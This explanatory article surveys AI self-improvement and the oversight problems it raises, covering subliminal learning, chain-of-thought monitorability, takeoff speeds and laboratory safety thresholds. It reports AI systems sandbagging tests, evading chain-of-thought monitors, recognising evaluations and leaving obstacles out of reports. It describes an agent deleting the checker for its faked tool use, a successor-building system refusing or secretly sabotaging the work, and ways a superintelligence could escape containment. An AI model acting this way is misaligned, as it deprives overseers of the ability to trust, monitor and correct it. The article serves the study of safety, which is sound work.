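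Whether a system would act on this reasoning depends on three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk, and aligning a successor with its own goals. Salib considers the six orders in which these could appear. He thinks recognising the risk is the easiest and alignment the hardest, so a system would recognise the risk before it could improve itself, and would then put off doing so until it had solved alignment. He predicts that AI progress will level off for a time near human ability, at least if AI systems get what they want. He also argues that AI systems could cooperate to avoid an arms race, perhaps more easily than humans can.

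### How well does Salib's argument hold up?

Salib identifies a gap in Omohundro's reasoning. More ability helps with almost any goal, but only if the improved system still has that goal. Omohundro's workaround of building other agents has the same problem, since those agents could have different goals.

A system may still have reason to improve itself even if keeping its goal is difficult. Suppose a system built to make paper clips could make 100 as it is. An improved version would make 1,000 if it kept the same goal and none if it did not. By its own standard, the system should improve itself whenever the chance of keeping the goal is above 10%. The threshold is lower if refusing is also risky. If developers would otherwise replace the system with a model that makes only 20 paper clips, the threshold falls to 2%.

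A successor also poses less of a threat to a system that values a result regardless of what produces it. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes an extreme case in which the weaker of two AIs with the same goals might destroy itself so that the stronger one could take control. Salib accepts that a system might welcome replacement by a perfectly aligned successor, but he expects most learned goals to refer to the system itself, because training usually rewards a system for what it does. That is plausible but not certain, since a system rewarded for repairing programs could learn to value working programs, whoever repairs them.

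The argument is also weaker for changes that seem likely to preserve a system's goals. Salib discusses two, exact copying and faster hardware. Exact copies would share the original's goals, though they might compete if those goals were self-referential. Faster hardware would carry less risk, but it would require visible physical work, and a mind running much faster might still develop new priorities. Salib says less about small edits to a scaffold, such as a better tool for viewing files, which leave the model's weights unchanged. A cautious system could accept many of these edits while refusing to retrain itself. The *SEABench* results suggest that it would still need to check them, because even a convenient tool can change how an agent treats private information.

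The main limitation is that developers direct most current self-improvement. The agents rewrote their scaffolds as assigned coding tasks, and ordinary programs selected which versions to keep. The agents gave no sign of weighing the change against a long-term goal of their own, so their cooperation is only weak evidence against Salib's argument, which concerns systems that plan ahead and recognise the risk.

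Salib acknowledges that humans could build dangerous systems without help from AI. But as AI systems take over more of the research, their willingness to help will matter more. A system that feared its successor could refuse the work, do it badly or secretly build its own goals into the successor. Any of these could slow progress or change its direction, but the developers would then be relying on a system that already put its own goals ahead of their instructions.

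## Why are the internal changes hard for humans to trace?

Developers need to notice if self-improvement makes a system less safe or shifts its goals. They can usually tell exactly what changed, but explaining why a change works is harder, and predicting what the changed system will do is harder still, especially when the change is in the weights. Some of these difficulties are technical, but others come from choices that developers could make differently.

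### What changed, why it works and what the system will do

Someone who inspects a self-modified system may want to know what changed, why the change works, or what the system will do from now on. Answering one of these questions may not help answer the others.

Suppose an agent edits one line of its scaffold so that its file viewer shows 3,000 lines instead of 300. A person can find the edit in seconds by comparing the old and new files. They can also easily guess why it helps (the agent can now see faults that were previously off-screen) and test the guess by rerunning the failed tasks. The agent's future behaviour is harder to predict, because the extra text takes up room in the model's context window and, in a long task, might crowd out an earlier instruction to leave certain files alone.

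Suppose the agent fine-tunes its model, which has seven billion weights. A program can subtract the old weights from the new ones and list every difference. A person reading one number per second would take about 220 years to finish the list, and would still not know what any of the numbers meant.

| Question | One-line scaffold edit | Update to seven billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| What changed? | A comparison of two files shows the line | Subtraction gives billions of exact but unlabelled differences |
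| Why does it work? | Reading the line and rerunning some tasks usually gives the answer | Experiments on the network give partial answers |
| What will the system do? | Tests give a rough idea, because the line acts through a model that nobody fully understands | Tests give a rougher idea, because the update could affect any behaviour |

### Selection does not favour readable designs

An evaluator that measures only performance gives no advantage to designs that people can understand. Adrian Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes a well-known example from electronics.

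Thompson used a chip made of small cells, in which a string of bits sets what each cell does and how the cells connect. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, using 100 cells in a corner of the chip. The circuit had no clock, the regular pulse that digital circuits normally use to keep time. Its genotype was the 1,800-bit string that configured those cells. A genetic algorithm loaded each candidate string into the real chip, measured how well the circuit separated the tones, and bred new strings from the better ones. After roughly 3,500 rounds, the algorithm had produced a circuit that separated the tones well.

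One can test whether the circuit needs a cell by holding that cell at a constant value and seeing whether performance drops. Many of the 100 cells turned out not to matter. But a few were essential to the circuit's correct performance (Elektor's *Circuit Shorts*, 2021), even though they looked useless on a wiring diagram because no chain of connections led from them to the working part of the circuit.

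Engineers normally use only effects that a wiring diagram can show. Thompson's algorithm scored the physical chip, so it could exploit any electrical property that raised the score, even one the diagram left out. As a result, Thompson could not use the diagram to explain how the design worked, although he knew every bit of it and could measure its response to both tones. Without an explanation, good results on one chip are weak evidence about how the same bits would perform on another chip or in other conditions.

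Today's self-editing agents make much more readable changes because their language models learned from human code. But selection does nothing to preserve that readability unless the evaluator also rewards it.

The purpose of an edit can be unclear even when the edit itself is readable. In *Hyperagents*, the procedure that writes the edits can itself be edited, and Zhang and colleagues note that its changes may be meant to improve performance many generations later. Someone who inspects only the version that introduced such a change may see no benefit. Edits can also come to depend on one another, so deleting a function that looks unused can break something several versions later.

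### Weights keep no readable record of their edits

Ordinary training makes thousands of small adjustments to the same set of numbers, the network's weights. A developer can log which examples the network saw and save copies of it along the way, but the log doesn't show what the network learned from each example. Each behaviour depends on many weights, and those weights also affect other behaviours. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) describes AI as "grown more than designed" and says the results of large training runs sometimes surprise the people who run them.

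Direct edits to the weights can leave a clearer record. When the model in Fan and colleagues' experiments weakened one direction in two matrices, it wrote the change as a short formula and had measurements to support it. But the formula did not show what else depended on those matrices.

After ordinary training, an inspector can look for an explanation in the data or in the differences between the old and new networks.

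### Training data can hide what a model learns

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that seems unrelated to that trait. They called this "subliminal learning".

1. A "teacher" model receives an instruction such as "You love cats", and then continues lists of random-looking numbers.
2. A program throws away any output that contains anything except numbers.
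3. A "student" trains on the remaining lists. It starts as a copy of the same model but never sees the instruction.
4. Researchers ask the student to name its favourite animal.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports this experiment on a model with seven billion weights. The model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers before training and in 91.1% after training on the cat-loving teacher's numbers. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no such instruction, chose cats in 2.9%, so training on numbers did not by itself cause the change.

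*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation based on steering vectors. A steering vector is a direction in a network's internal activity, and shifting the activity in that direction changes the network's behaviour. The instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's activity in such a direction, which makes the word "cat" more likely and, as a side effect, slightly alters which numbers the teacher picks. The student can match those numbers better by shifting its own activity the same way, so training produces the shift and, with it, a liking for cats.

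The side effect on numbers depends on the details of the particular network, which would explain why transfer between different models is weaker. Self-improvement doesn't benefit from this weaker transfer, because a system that trains on its own output has the same starting weights as its teacher.

Reading the lists would not reveal the trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes artificial lists that matched a biased teacher's only in how often each number appeared. Across four traits and three versions of a small model, these lists produced 40% to 92% of the original effect, so much of the signal is in the overall frequencies rather than in any particular list. A statistician could notice that the frequencies were unusual but would have no reason to connect them with cats.

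#### How robust is the effect?

Researchers disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. Most experiments use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to each matrix. The "rank" of the correction is the number of independent directions in which it can change the matrix.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when training could change all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning was a fragile by-product of LoRA.

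Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They tuned the size of the training steps separately for each rank, because the best size depends on the rank, and found that transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 training examples, the student named cats 87% of the time at rank 1 and 3% of the time when all its weights could change.

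That last figure seems to support Nief and colleagues, but Feng and colleagues also found that the effect doesn't depend on LoRA's particular design. Transfer also grew stronger when they penalised large changes to a high-rank correction or added more distinct examples. Full fine-tuning needed far more data than low-rank training to pass on the trait. Feng and colleagues suggest that anything pushing training towards a simpler solution can strengthen the effect, because the simplest way to imitate the teacher's numbers may be to adopt its preference. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* also reports transfer when all the weights of a small model could change.

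The evidence mostly concerns simple preferences. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports that instructing a teacher in the usual way passed on a meaningful preference in only one of the four models tested. This method failed to pass on a more complex idea, "AI is superior to humans", at all, although the paper also proposes a stronger method. These results don't show that a complicated long-term goal would pass unnoticed from one generation to the next.

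Inspecting the data can also work better than the number experiments suggest. In a variant called phantom transfer, the teacher answers ordinary questions, and a filter removes answers that hint at its preference. The student still acquires the preference, even when it and the teacher are different models. But according to Feng and colleagues, later investigators found that people and language models could often identify the preference by reading the filtered answers.

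Testing the student can also mislead. When asked for their favourite animal, many of the students that Feng and colleagues trained answered "Qwen", the name of the model. A one-word test would have missed the teacher's preference in these students, yet they kept mentioning the teacher's favourite animal in stories and other everyday answers.

### Comparing two versions of a network

An inspector who learns nothing from the data can compare the network before and after training. Subliminal learning is a good test of this approach because researchers know which behaviour changed and can look for its cause. Nief and colleagues did so using the structure of a LoRA correction:

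W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here W₀ is an original weight matrix, BA is the product of two much smaller matrices, r is the rank, and α sets the strength of the correction. If W₀ has 3,584 rows and columns, it contains about 12.8 million numbers, whereas a correction of rank 1 needs only 7,168. The correction stays separate from W₀, so researchers can switch it on and off.

Nief and colleagues switched the correction on for some words of the input and off for others. Their model's standard instructions began "You are Qwen". Most of the new preference for cats or eagles remained when the correction was active only at the word "Qwen", and the preference almost vanished when it was active everywhere else. They then narrowed the effect to one type of component in the first half of the network's layers.

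They also split the correction into directions, ordered by how much each contributed to the weight change. At ranks below 64, the largest direction alone recovered most of the preference.

In a third experiment, they copied internal activity from the changed model into the original one as it processed a question. This technique, activation patching, tests whether the activity causes the behaviour or just accompanies it. The original model then showed the preference, but not when they copied activity only at the final position before the answer. The network evidently needs its later layers to pass the signal along.

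Together, these methods traced a preference learned from 10,000 lists of numbers to a single word and, in the smaller corrections, mostly to a single direction. This partly explains why the change worked. But each method measures how much of a known behaviour remains when part of the update is missing, so none would have identified the new behaviours if Nief and colleagues had not known which ones to look for. They also acknowledge that parts of the update may interfere with one another. A weak effect from everything except "Qwen" therefore doesn't rule out a strong effect from some smaller combination.

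Predicting behaviour is even harder, as one of their results illustrates. They fine-tuned a model on numbers produced by a teacher model that favoured wolves, with instructions that began "You are ChatGPT". Before fine-tuning, the model's answers mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time. After fine-tuning at rank 8, the rate was 97.9% under the same instructions, 13.0% with no instructions, and 0.9% under instructions that began "You are Qwen". Testing the model only under the Qwen instructions would have suggested that fine-tuning had made it less likely to mention wolves.

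### When the written reasoning leaves something out

An agent that edits itself usually writes out its reasoning first, and this chain of thought is the most convenient record of why it made a change. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommended more research on using chains of thought for oversight, but warned that some misbehaviour would go unnoticed.

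Korbak (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, argued that monitoring a model's chain of thought works because the standard design of language models forces them to write down intermediate steps on difficult problems, and because they struggle to leave information out even when told to. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) found that monitoring this text could be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that current models still had trouble controlling their chains of thought, even when they knew someone was monitoring them.

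Both reasons had weakened by September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how much a monitor could learn from the model's chain of thought.

One set of tests measured how well a model could control its written reasoning. The model had to answer a question while following a rule about that reasoning, such as writing it all in lowercase. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens (pieces of words) long, Astra followed the rule in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. In one example, the rule was to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the right answer, so the text did not record the computation that produced it.

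Astra also needs written reasoning less. The UK AI Security Institute gave models mathematics problems and required immediate answers. Astra could handle problems that take people 30.9 minutes, up from 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Under ordinary conditions, monitorability declined mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought, some of them empty. The gap largely closed when Astra wrote as much as its predecessor, but not in every test. In some cases, OpenAI changed the prompt in a way that shifted the model's answer, and the model then gave unrelated reasons for that answer in its chain of thought. A plausible but wrong explanation is harder to notice than a missing one.

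OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the most worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors. It adds that in other tests Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text. In one set of sabotage tests, a specialised monitor that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught nearly every attempt.

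Monitors did much worse at spotting deliberate underperformance, where the only outward sign is a wrong answer or a failed task. In a self-improvement loop, a system that can fail selected tests without being caught could influence which version is kept.

Pachocki gives three causes for the decline. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise those messages, so it is harder to keep the reasoning free of training pressure. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. All three trends could continue as models improve, whatever the network's design.

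#### Reasoning that never becomes text

A different design, the looped transformer, could remove written reasoning more directly. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model…* (Kahn, 2026) explains this design, which OpenAI used for part of Astra.

A standard reasoning model passes information through its layers once to produce each piece of text, then takes that text as input for the next piece, so a long line of reasoning has to pass through words. In a looped transformer, the output of a block of layers goes back into the same block several times. Each pass can advance the reasoning, but the intermediate results are numbers that people cannot read. Kahn reports that, in some studies, this design matched the performance of standard models with 50% to 90% less computing power, which gives developers a strong reason to adopt it.

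OpenAI says it limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible, and it is "quite confident" that design changes did not cause the model's greater control over its chain of thought. Several of the experts Kahn quotes worried less about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies could take the technique further. A self-improvement loop could also take it further without anyone deciding to. If the loop can change the network's design and its evaluator rewards speed and low cost, it will tend to keep any variant that saves computing power by writing out less of its reasoning.

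### More changes than people can review

Even changes that people can understand one at a time may come too fast for them to check. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as systems overtake their overseers, "especially at machine scale and speed". If AI also accelerated research, people would have little time to notice a problem and react.

The Darwin Gödel Machine made 80 new agents in about two weeks. A person who can review 20 edits a day could review them all in four days. A loop 100 times as fast would make 8,000 in the same time, and reviewing those in ten working days would take 40 people. Checking how the edits interact would be harder, because 80 edits form 3,160 pairs and 8,000 form about 32 million.

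These figures overstate the work, because a developer needs to review only the edits in an agent's own lineage before using it. In the program searches that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, the best program's lineage was typically about six steps long. The rejected variants matter less, as long as they ran in an environment where they could not affect anything outside it. Reviewing only the winner's lineage does not work if the variants have already acted in the world, or if each step is a round of training instead of a readable edit.

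Shah and colleagues propose using AI systems to help with oversight, which would let review keep pace with the changes. People would then have to establish that the AI reviewers were reliable. A reviewer built from the same model as the system it checks might miss the same problems that system does.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

No program can read modified systems and correctly determine in every case whether they are safe. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s. The theorem concerns properties of a program's behavior rather than its code. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.

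The proof shows that if a checker could always determine, for example, whether a program ever deletes a user's files, it could be used to solve a problem already known to be unsolvable.

1. Take any program P and any input x.
2. Write a new program Q that runs P on x without letting it touch the files, and deletes the files once P has finished.
3. Q deletes the files only if P eventually stops.
4. The checker's verdict on Q would therefore reveal whether P stops on x.

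Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for all programs and inputs, so the checker cannot exist.

The theorem still allows a checker that classifies many programs correctly and returns "don't know" for the rest. Developers can also write programs in a form that makes checking easy. For example, if a language only allows loops with a fixed number of repetitions, every program in it stops. A scaffold can route all deletions through a few lines of code that require a person's approval. If nothing can bypass or change those lines, a reviewer can verify the safeguard without understanding the model.

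A similar rule could let a self-improving system install only changes that a fixed checker can verify, though the system would then miss some improvements, as the Gödel machine does.

The main obstacle for neural networks is the size of the network and its input space, not Rice's theorem. The theorem applies to programs with no limit on their memory, while a network of fixed size that reads a limited amount of text has a finite number of possible inputs. In principle, someone could test them all, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and inputs 1,000 tokens long, there are about 10^4,699 of them. Shortcuts for particular networks remain mathematically possible.

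### What records and interpretability can recover

In some ways, a self-modifying program is easier to investigate than anything in biology. Ordinary software tools record every edit to a scaffold. The archive in *Hyperagents* keeps earlier agents and their test results, and developers can rerun any of these agents, whereas biologists cannot rerun the extinct ancestors of a living species.

With an archive of this kind, a developer can find when a fault appeared. Suppose an agent with 64 ancestors starts to leak private data. The developer can test the version halfway along the lineage for the leak, then search only the earlier or later half in the same way. Six or seven tests are enough to find the first faulty version, as long as the fault persisted after it appeared and the test reliably detects it. The developer can then read the edit that introduced it. A complete record also makes some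 kinds of cheating easy to see. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, an agent deleted the code meant to detect its faked tool use.

Someone has to notice a fault before anyone can trace it. Later rounds of improvement may not remove it. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found that a flaw introduced through a contaminated benchmark often persists in later versions.

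Developers can also keep a copy of each version of the weights, so they can go back to an earlier network even if they cannot explain the later one. Interpretability researchers try to explain how a network's internal activity produces its behaviour. They can stop a network at any point, alter one part and run it again under identical conditions, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain.

Interpretability can sometimes help predict the result of training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* finds that if a trait's steering vector doesn't produce the trait in the original model, the trait doesn't pass to a student model either. In principle, a developer could run that check before training. But the finding may not hold generally. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports a similar link in a small model, but the link was no longer detectable after accounting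 for how strongly the teacher held the preference.

Current methods give only partial explanations. Pachocki compares the field to neuroscience because researchers can understand small mechanisms inside a network, but its overall behaviour "evades a description we can fully understand". He hopes to combine chain-of-thought monitoring with monitors trained to read a network's internal activity, which could still work when a model writes little or nothing down. Those monitors would also be neural networks, so developers would have to test them on cases with known answers. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress in general.

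## How could self-redesign lead to catastrophe, and what could interrupt it?

Self-redesign could lead to catastrophe if the cycle of self-improvement continued, people could no longer check the systems it produced, and a system with harmful goals gained enough power to act on them before anyone could stop it. There is now evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, and that agents can lose safe behaviour as they modify themselves. Only argument supports the later steps, in which a system takes power and nobody can take it back. Catastrophe would require every step, so developers and governments can try to interrupt the process at several points.

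### The conditions for a catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, set out the argument as a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to work out which combinations of failures would cause an accident. The accident here is a global catastrophe caused by an artificial superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. It happens only if all six of these conditions hold:

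1. Recursive self-improvement can produce a superintelligence.
2. People build a seed AI that can start the process.
3. Containment fails, so the superintelligence gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world.
4. Human attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from causing harm.

Containment includes limits on self-improvement as well as restrictions on the finished system. Developers may never try to make the system's goals safe, or their attempts may fail because the theory is wrong, because programmers implement a good theory badly, or because an adversary interferes.

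Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities. If, for illustration, each condition had a 50% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the chance of all six holding would be about 1.6%. At 90% each, it would be 53%. A long list of conditions is reassuring only if some of them are unlikely even after the earlier ones have been met. But a system capable enough to escape containment might also be very hard to deter.

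Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add routes to catastrophe that start with human misuse, careless organisations or competition between developers. None of these requires a conscious or hostile machine. They also separate three outcomes: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. Evidence for one step towards these outcomes is not evidence for the rest. Anyone arguing that humans would go extinct has to explain why people scattered across the world in very different circumstances would all fail to survive.

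Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem of oversight as a gap between two quantities that change over time:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the ability of AI systems to do things that have serious consequences. C_control stands for the ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. Neither has an agreed unit, so the formula is shorthand and can't be used to measure the gap. The gap widens when capability grows faster than control, though there may still be a safe margin. A gap that isn't growing may already be dangerous.

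### Which links have evidence?

The table sets out the argument in the order in which events would probably happen.

| Link | Evidence so far | What still rests on argument |
|---|---|---|
| A loop begins | Agents have improved their own scaffolds, and models have edited their own weights | That an AI system will direct the whole process of building its successor |
| The loop continues | AI appears to have sped up progress at one leading laboratory | That faster progress will keep producing further acceleration |
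| Capability outruns oversight | Some newer models reveal less in their written reasoning and recognise tests more often | That other ways of monitoring them will also fail |
| Goals diverge | Selection has rewarded cheating, and agents have lost safety behaviour while improving | That a system will acquire a lasting goal that conflicts with human interests |
| The system gains the means to do great harm | Models can find and exploit unknown flaws in software | That such abilities would give a system power over society |
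| Correction fails | Models have resisted or evaded some tests of oversight | That nobody could stop, restore or replace the system |

The evidence about the loop's speed became stronger in November 2026. METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with considerable uncertainty, and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

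The self-improvement loop could still stall despite this result. Anthropic's researchers direct the work and mostly use the models as assistants. The estimate relies on an index of tasks that are easy to check, and METR warned that this could exaggerate the improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow in the comparison period. AI could double the speed of checkable work once, with people still having to do the slow experiments and make the difficult judgements. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

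*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. Companies may have such systems that they have not disclosed.

One reason to doubt that a system's goals would diverge is that a sufficiently intelligent system might become cooperative because cooperation benefits it, a possibility Barrett and Baum discuss. But cooperation is often beneficial because others can help or retaliate, and a system with a decisive advantage would need their help less and have less to fear from them.

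The other reply is that developers test for harmful goals. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that was widespread and undetected. It based this partly on experience with earlier models and partly on direct assessments. But it acknowledged that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale. A successful self-improvement loop would produce a large jump in ability, and experience with earlier models is least useful after such a jump.

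The link between intelligence and power is also open to dispute. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts in an internal test based on recently disclosed browser flaws, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The new model also found previously unknown flaws in widely used systems, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). But no model broke into a fully protected target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges. Even a system that could solve them would need equipment, money and human cooperation to control much of the physical world. It might already have some of these if people had put it in charge of important institutions.

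### Fast and slow routes

Barrett and Baum distinguish a hard takeoff, which happens too quickly for people to intervene, from a soft takeoff, which leaves them time to do so. A hard takeoff could come from better software, faster hardware or a sudden abundance of existing hardware.

A fast route is dangerous because checking takes time. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez describes how each more powerful model arrives sooner, leaving developers less time to verify it before it helps build the next. In the earlier example, returns to research, r, are 2 and the first doubling of capability takes 12 months. A two-month safety review would fit inside each of the first six doublings, but the seventh would take only about six weeks. Developers would then have to delay the loop or let an unreviewed system continue it.

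The speed of takeoff also affects how developers could make a system's goals safe. Some researchers want a mathematical proof of safety before the seed AI starts improving itself. Others want to shape its goals with rewards and punishments as it develops, as parents do with a child. This training needs a soft takeoff, because a hard one would leave no time for it.

If self-redesign leads to catastrophe slowly, people have time to intervene but no obvious reason to. Suppose an agent asks permission before sharing private data in 99% of cases, and that rate falls by 0.3 percentage points with each new version. In a test with 500 cases, the measured difference between two versions typically varies by about 0.6 points by chance, so a developer who compared each version only with the previous one would probably miss the decline. After 50 versions, the agent would ask in only 84% of cases.

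Someone could also introduce a fault deliberately. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI research agents have access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who compromised one of these agents could subtly influence later systems. If developers discovered the fault only after several generations, every version they still used might have inherited it.

Dependence on AI can also make correction fail slowly. In Sienicki and Sienicki's account, people gradually hand important decisions to AI, lose the ability to make them themselves, and finally lose any realistic way to take them back. Delegation alone does not cause this, since a hospital that uses AI to schedule operations can return to human scheduling if its staff know how. But if nobody there does, and hundreds of other hospitals rely on the same system, switching it off could do so much immediate harm that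 people leave a known fault in place.

### What the safeguards would detect

#### Measuring automation

Tracking how much of AI research is automated could help people notice a self-improvement loop starting or speeding up. Useful figures include how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs and how many improvements come from AI-generated ideas. Sarma and colleagues found that no leading laboratory reports these figures systematically.

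Simpler measures, such as informal polls, can mislead. Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model estimated in such polls that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because faster individuals do not make a whole company faster by the same amount.

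The blogger thezvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI has proposed using perplexity to monitor the pace of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower figures being better. A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. OpenAI published how perplexity had changed over time for its models' pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. The measure could show faster progress in pretraining, but it would miss improvements from later training or a better scaffold.

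#### Held-out tests

Held-out tests, which the system cannot see during the search, can reveal that an agent has overfitted its benchmark or lost a safety behaviour. To catch slow drift, developers need to compare each version with an old baseline as well as with its parent. The tests become less useful if an improvement loop repeatedly uses their results to choose between versions, because selection can then favour agents that happen to do well on those tests.

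Tests also fail if the system behaves well only when it recognises them. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found more signs of this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and found that the newer model was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. An evaluation-aware model isn't necessarily deceiving anyone, but its good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave outside tests.

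#### Isolation and rollback

Isolation means running new versions in a controlled environment, where they cannot affect anything outside it. This limits the harm from a bad variant, and monitoring the boundary can reveal attempts to get out. Rollback means returning to an earlier version after someone finds a fault.

Barrett and Baum describe several ways a superintelligence might escape containment. It might persuade its guards, communicate through a channel the designers had overlooked, or pretend to malfunction so that someone temporarily disables the containment. Rolling the system back to an earlier version cannot undo what it has already done outside, and does not help if that version has the same fault.

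#### Human approval

A person who must approve each change before the loop adopts it can catch an edit that removes a safeguard or has no clear purpose. This works best for small changes to readable code. For changes to a model's weights, the reviewer depends on test results and the system's own reports about its work. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of such reports. Approval can also become a formality if there are too many changes or if refusing one would delay a valuable product.

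Reviewers with limited time could focus on changes that are hard to reverse, such as giving a model access to new systems or letting it help train its successor. However, the small edits they skipped could together change the model substantially.

#### Independent reviewers

Outside experts can find problems that a company has overlooked or has reason to understate. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it estimated a factor just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR read both versions and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development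 amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR's assessment also shows the limits of outside review. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He may be right, but withholding the evidence means the public has to trust METR's judgement. Reviewers can also identify a danger but have no authority to stop the work.

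All five safeguards have to work before a system becomes superintelligent. Barrett and Baum assume in part of their model that humans can no longer correct its goals after that point.

### The laboratories' thresholds

The leading laboratories have set levels of AI research ability at which they intend to add safeguards. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defined the "High" level for self-improvement as roughly equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The next level, "Critical", meant fully automated AI research, or a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

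GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model at the High level that OpenAI has released outside the company (OpenAI, *GPT-6.2 System Card*, 17 November 2026). Before using the model more widely in its own programming work, OpenAI tested the model's behaviour and improved the isolation of its research environments. It also built Control Room, a central system that monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. Reaching High led to more precautions but did not prevent the model's release.

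Anthropic's threshold is the point at which AI doubles the company's pace of progress. By then, it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all its internal AI development. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a financial filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models.

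A day earlier, the company had judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that both statements can be true, because the earlier one concerns a single model and the later one concerns the direction of the company's research. Judging by expected models has a safety advantage because a company that waits for clear evidence of a doubling may find it only after the faster research has already produced more capable systems.

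The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also had two levels. A model would reach one if it substantially accelerated AI progress beyond historical rates. It would reach the other if it could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. These definitions differ from OpenAI's and Anthropic's, so one company could report crossing a threshold while another with equally capable models did not.

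### Proposals to slow the loop

Developers and politicians have also proposed rules that would apply to the whole industry. An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026. In September, OpenAI proposed requiring a safety case before training could continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This would interrupt the self-improvement loop before a more capable model existed. However, a safety case is only as reliable as its tests, and someone other than the developer needs to check it.

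That same month, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress so that work on preventing harm could keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, reviewers embedded in companies, limits on the overall pace of development, and a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

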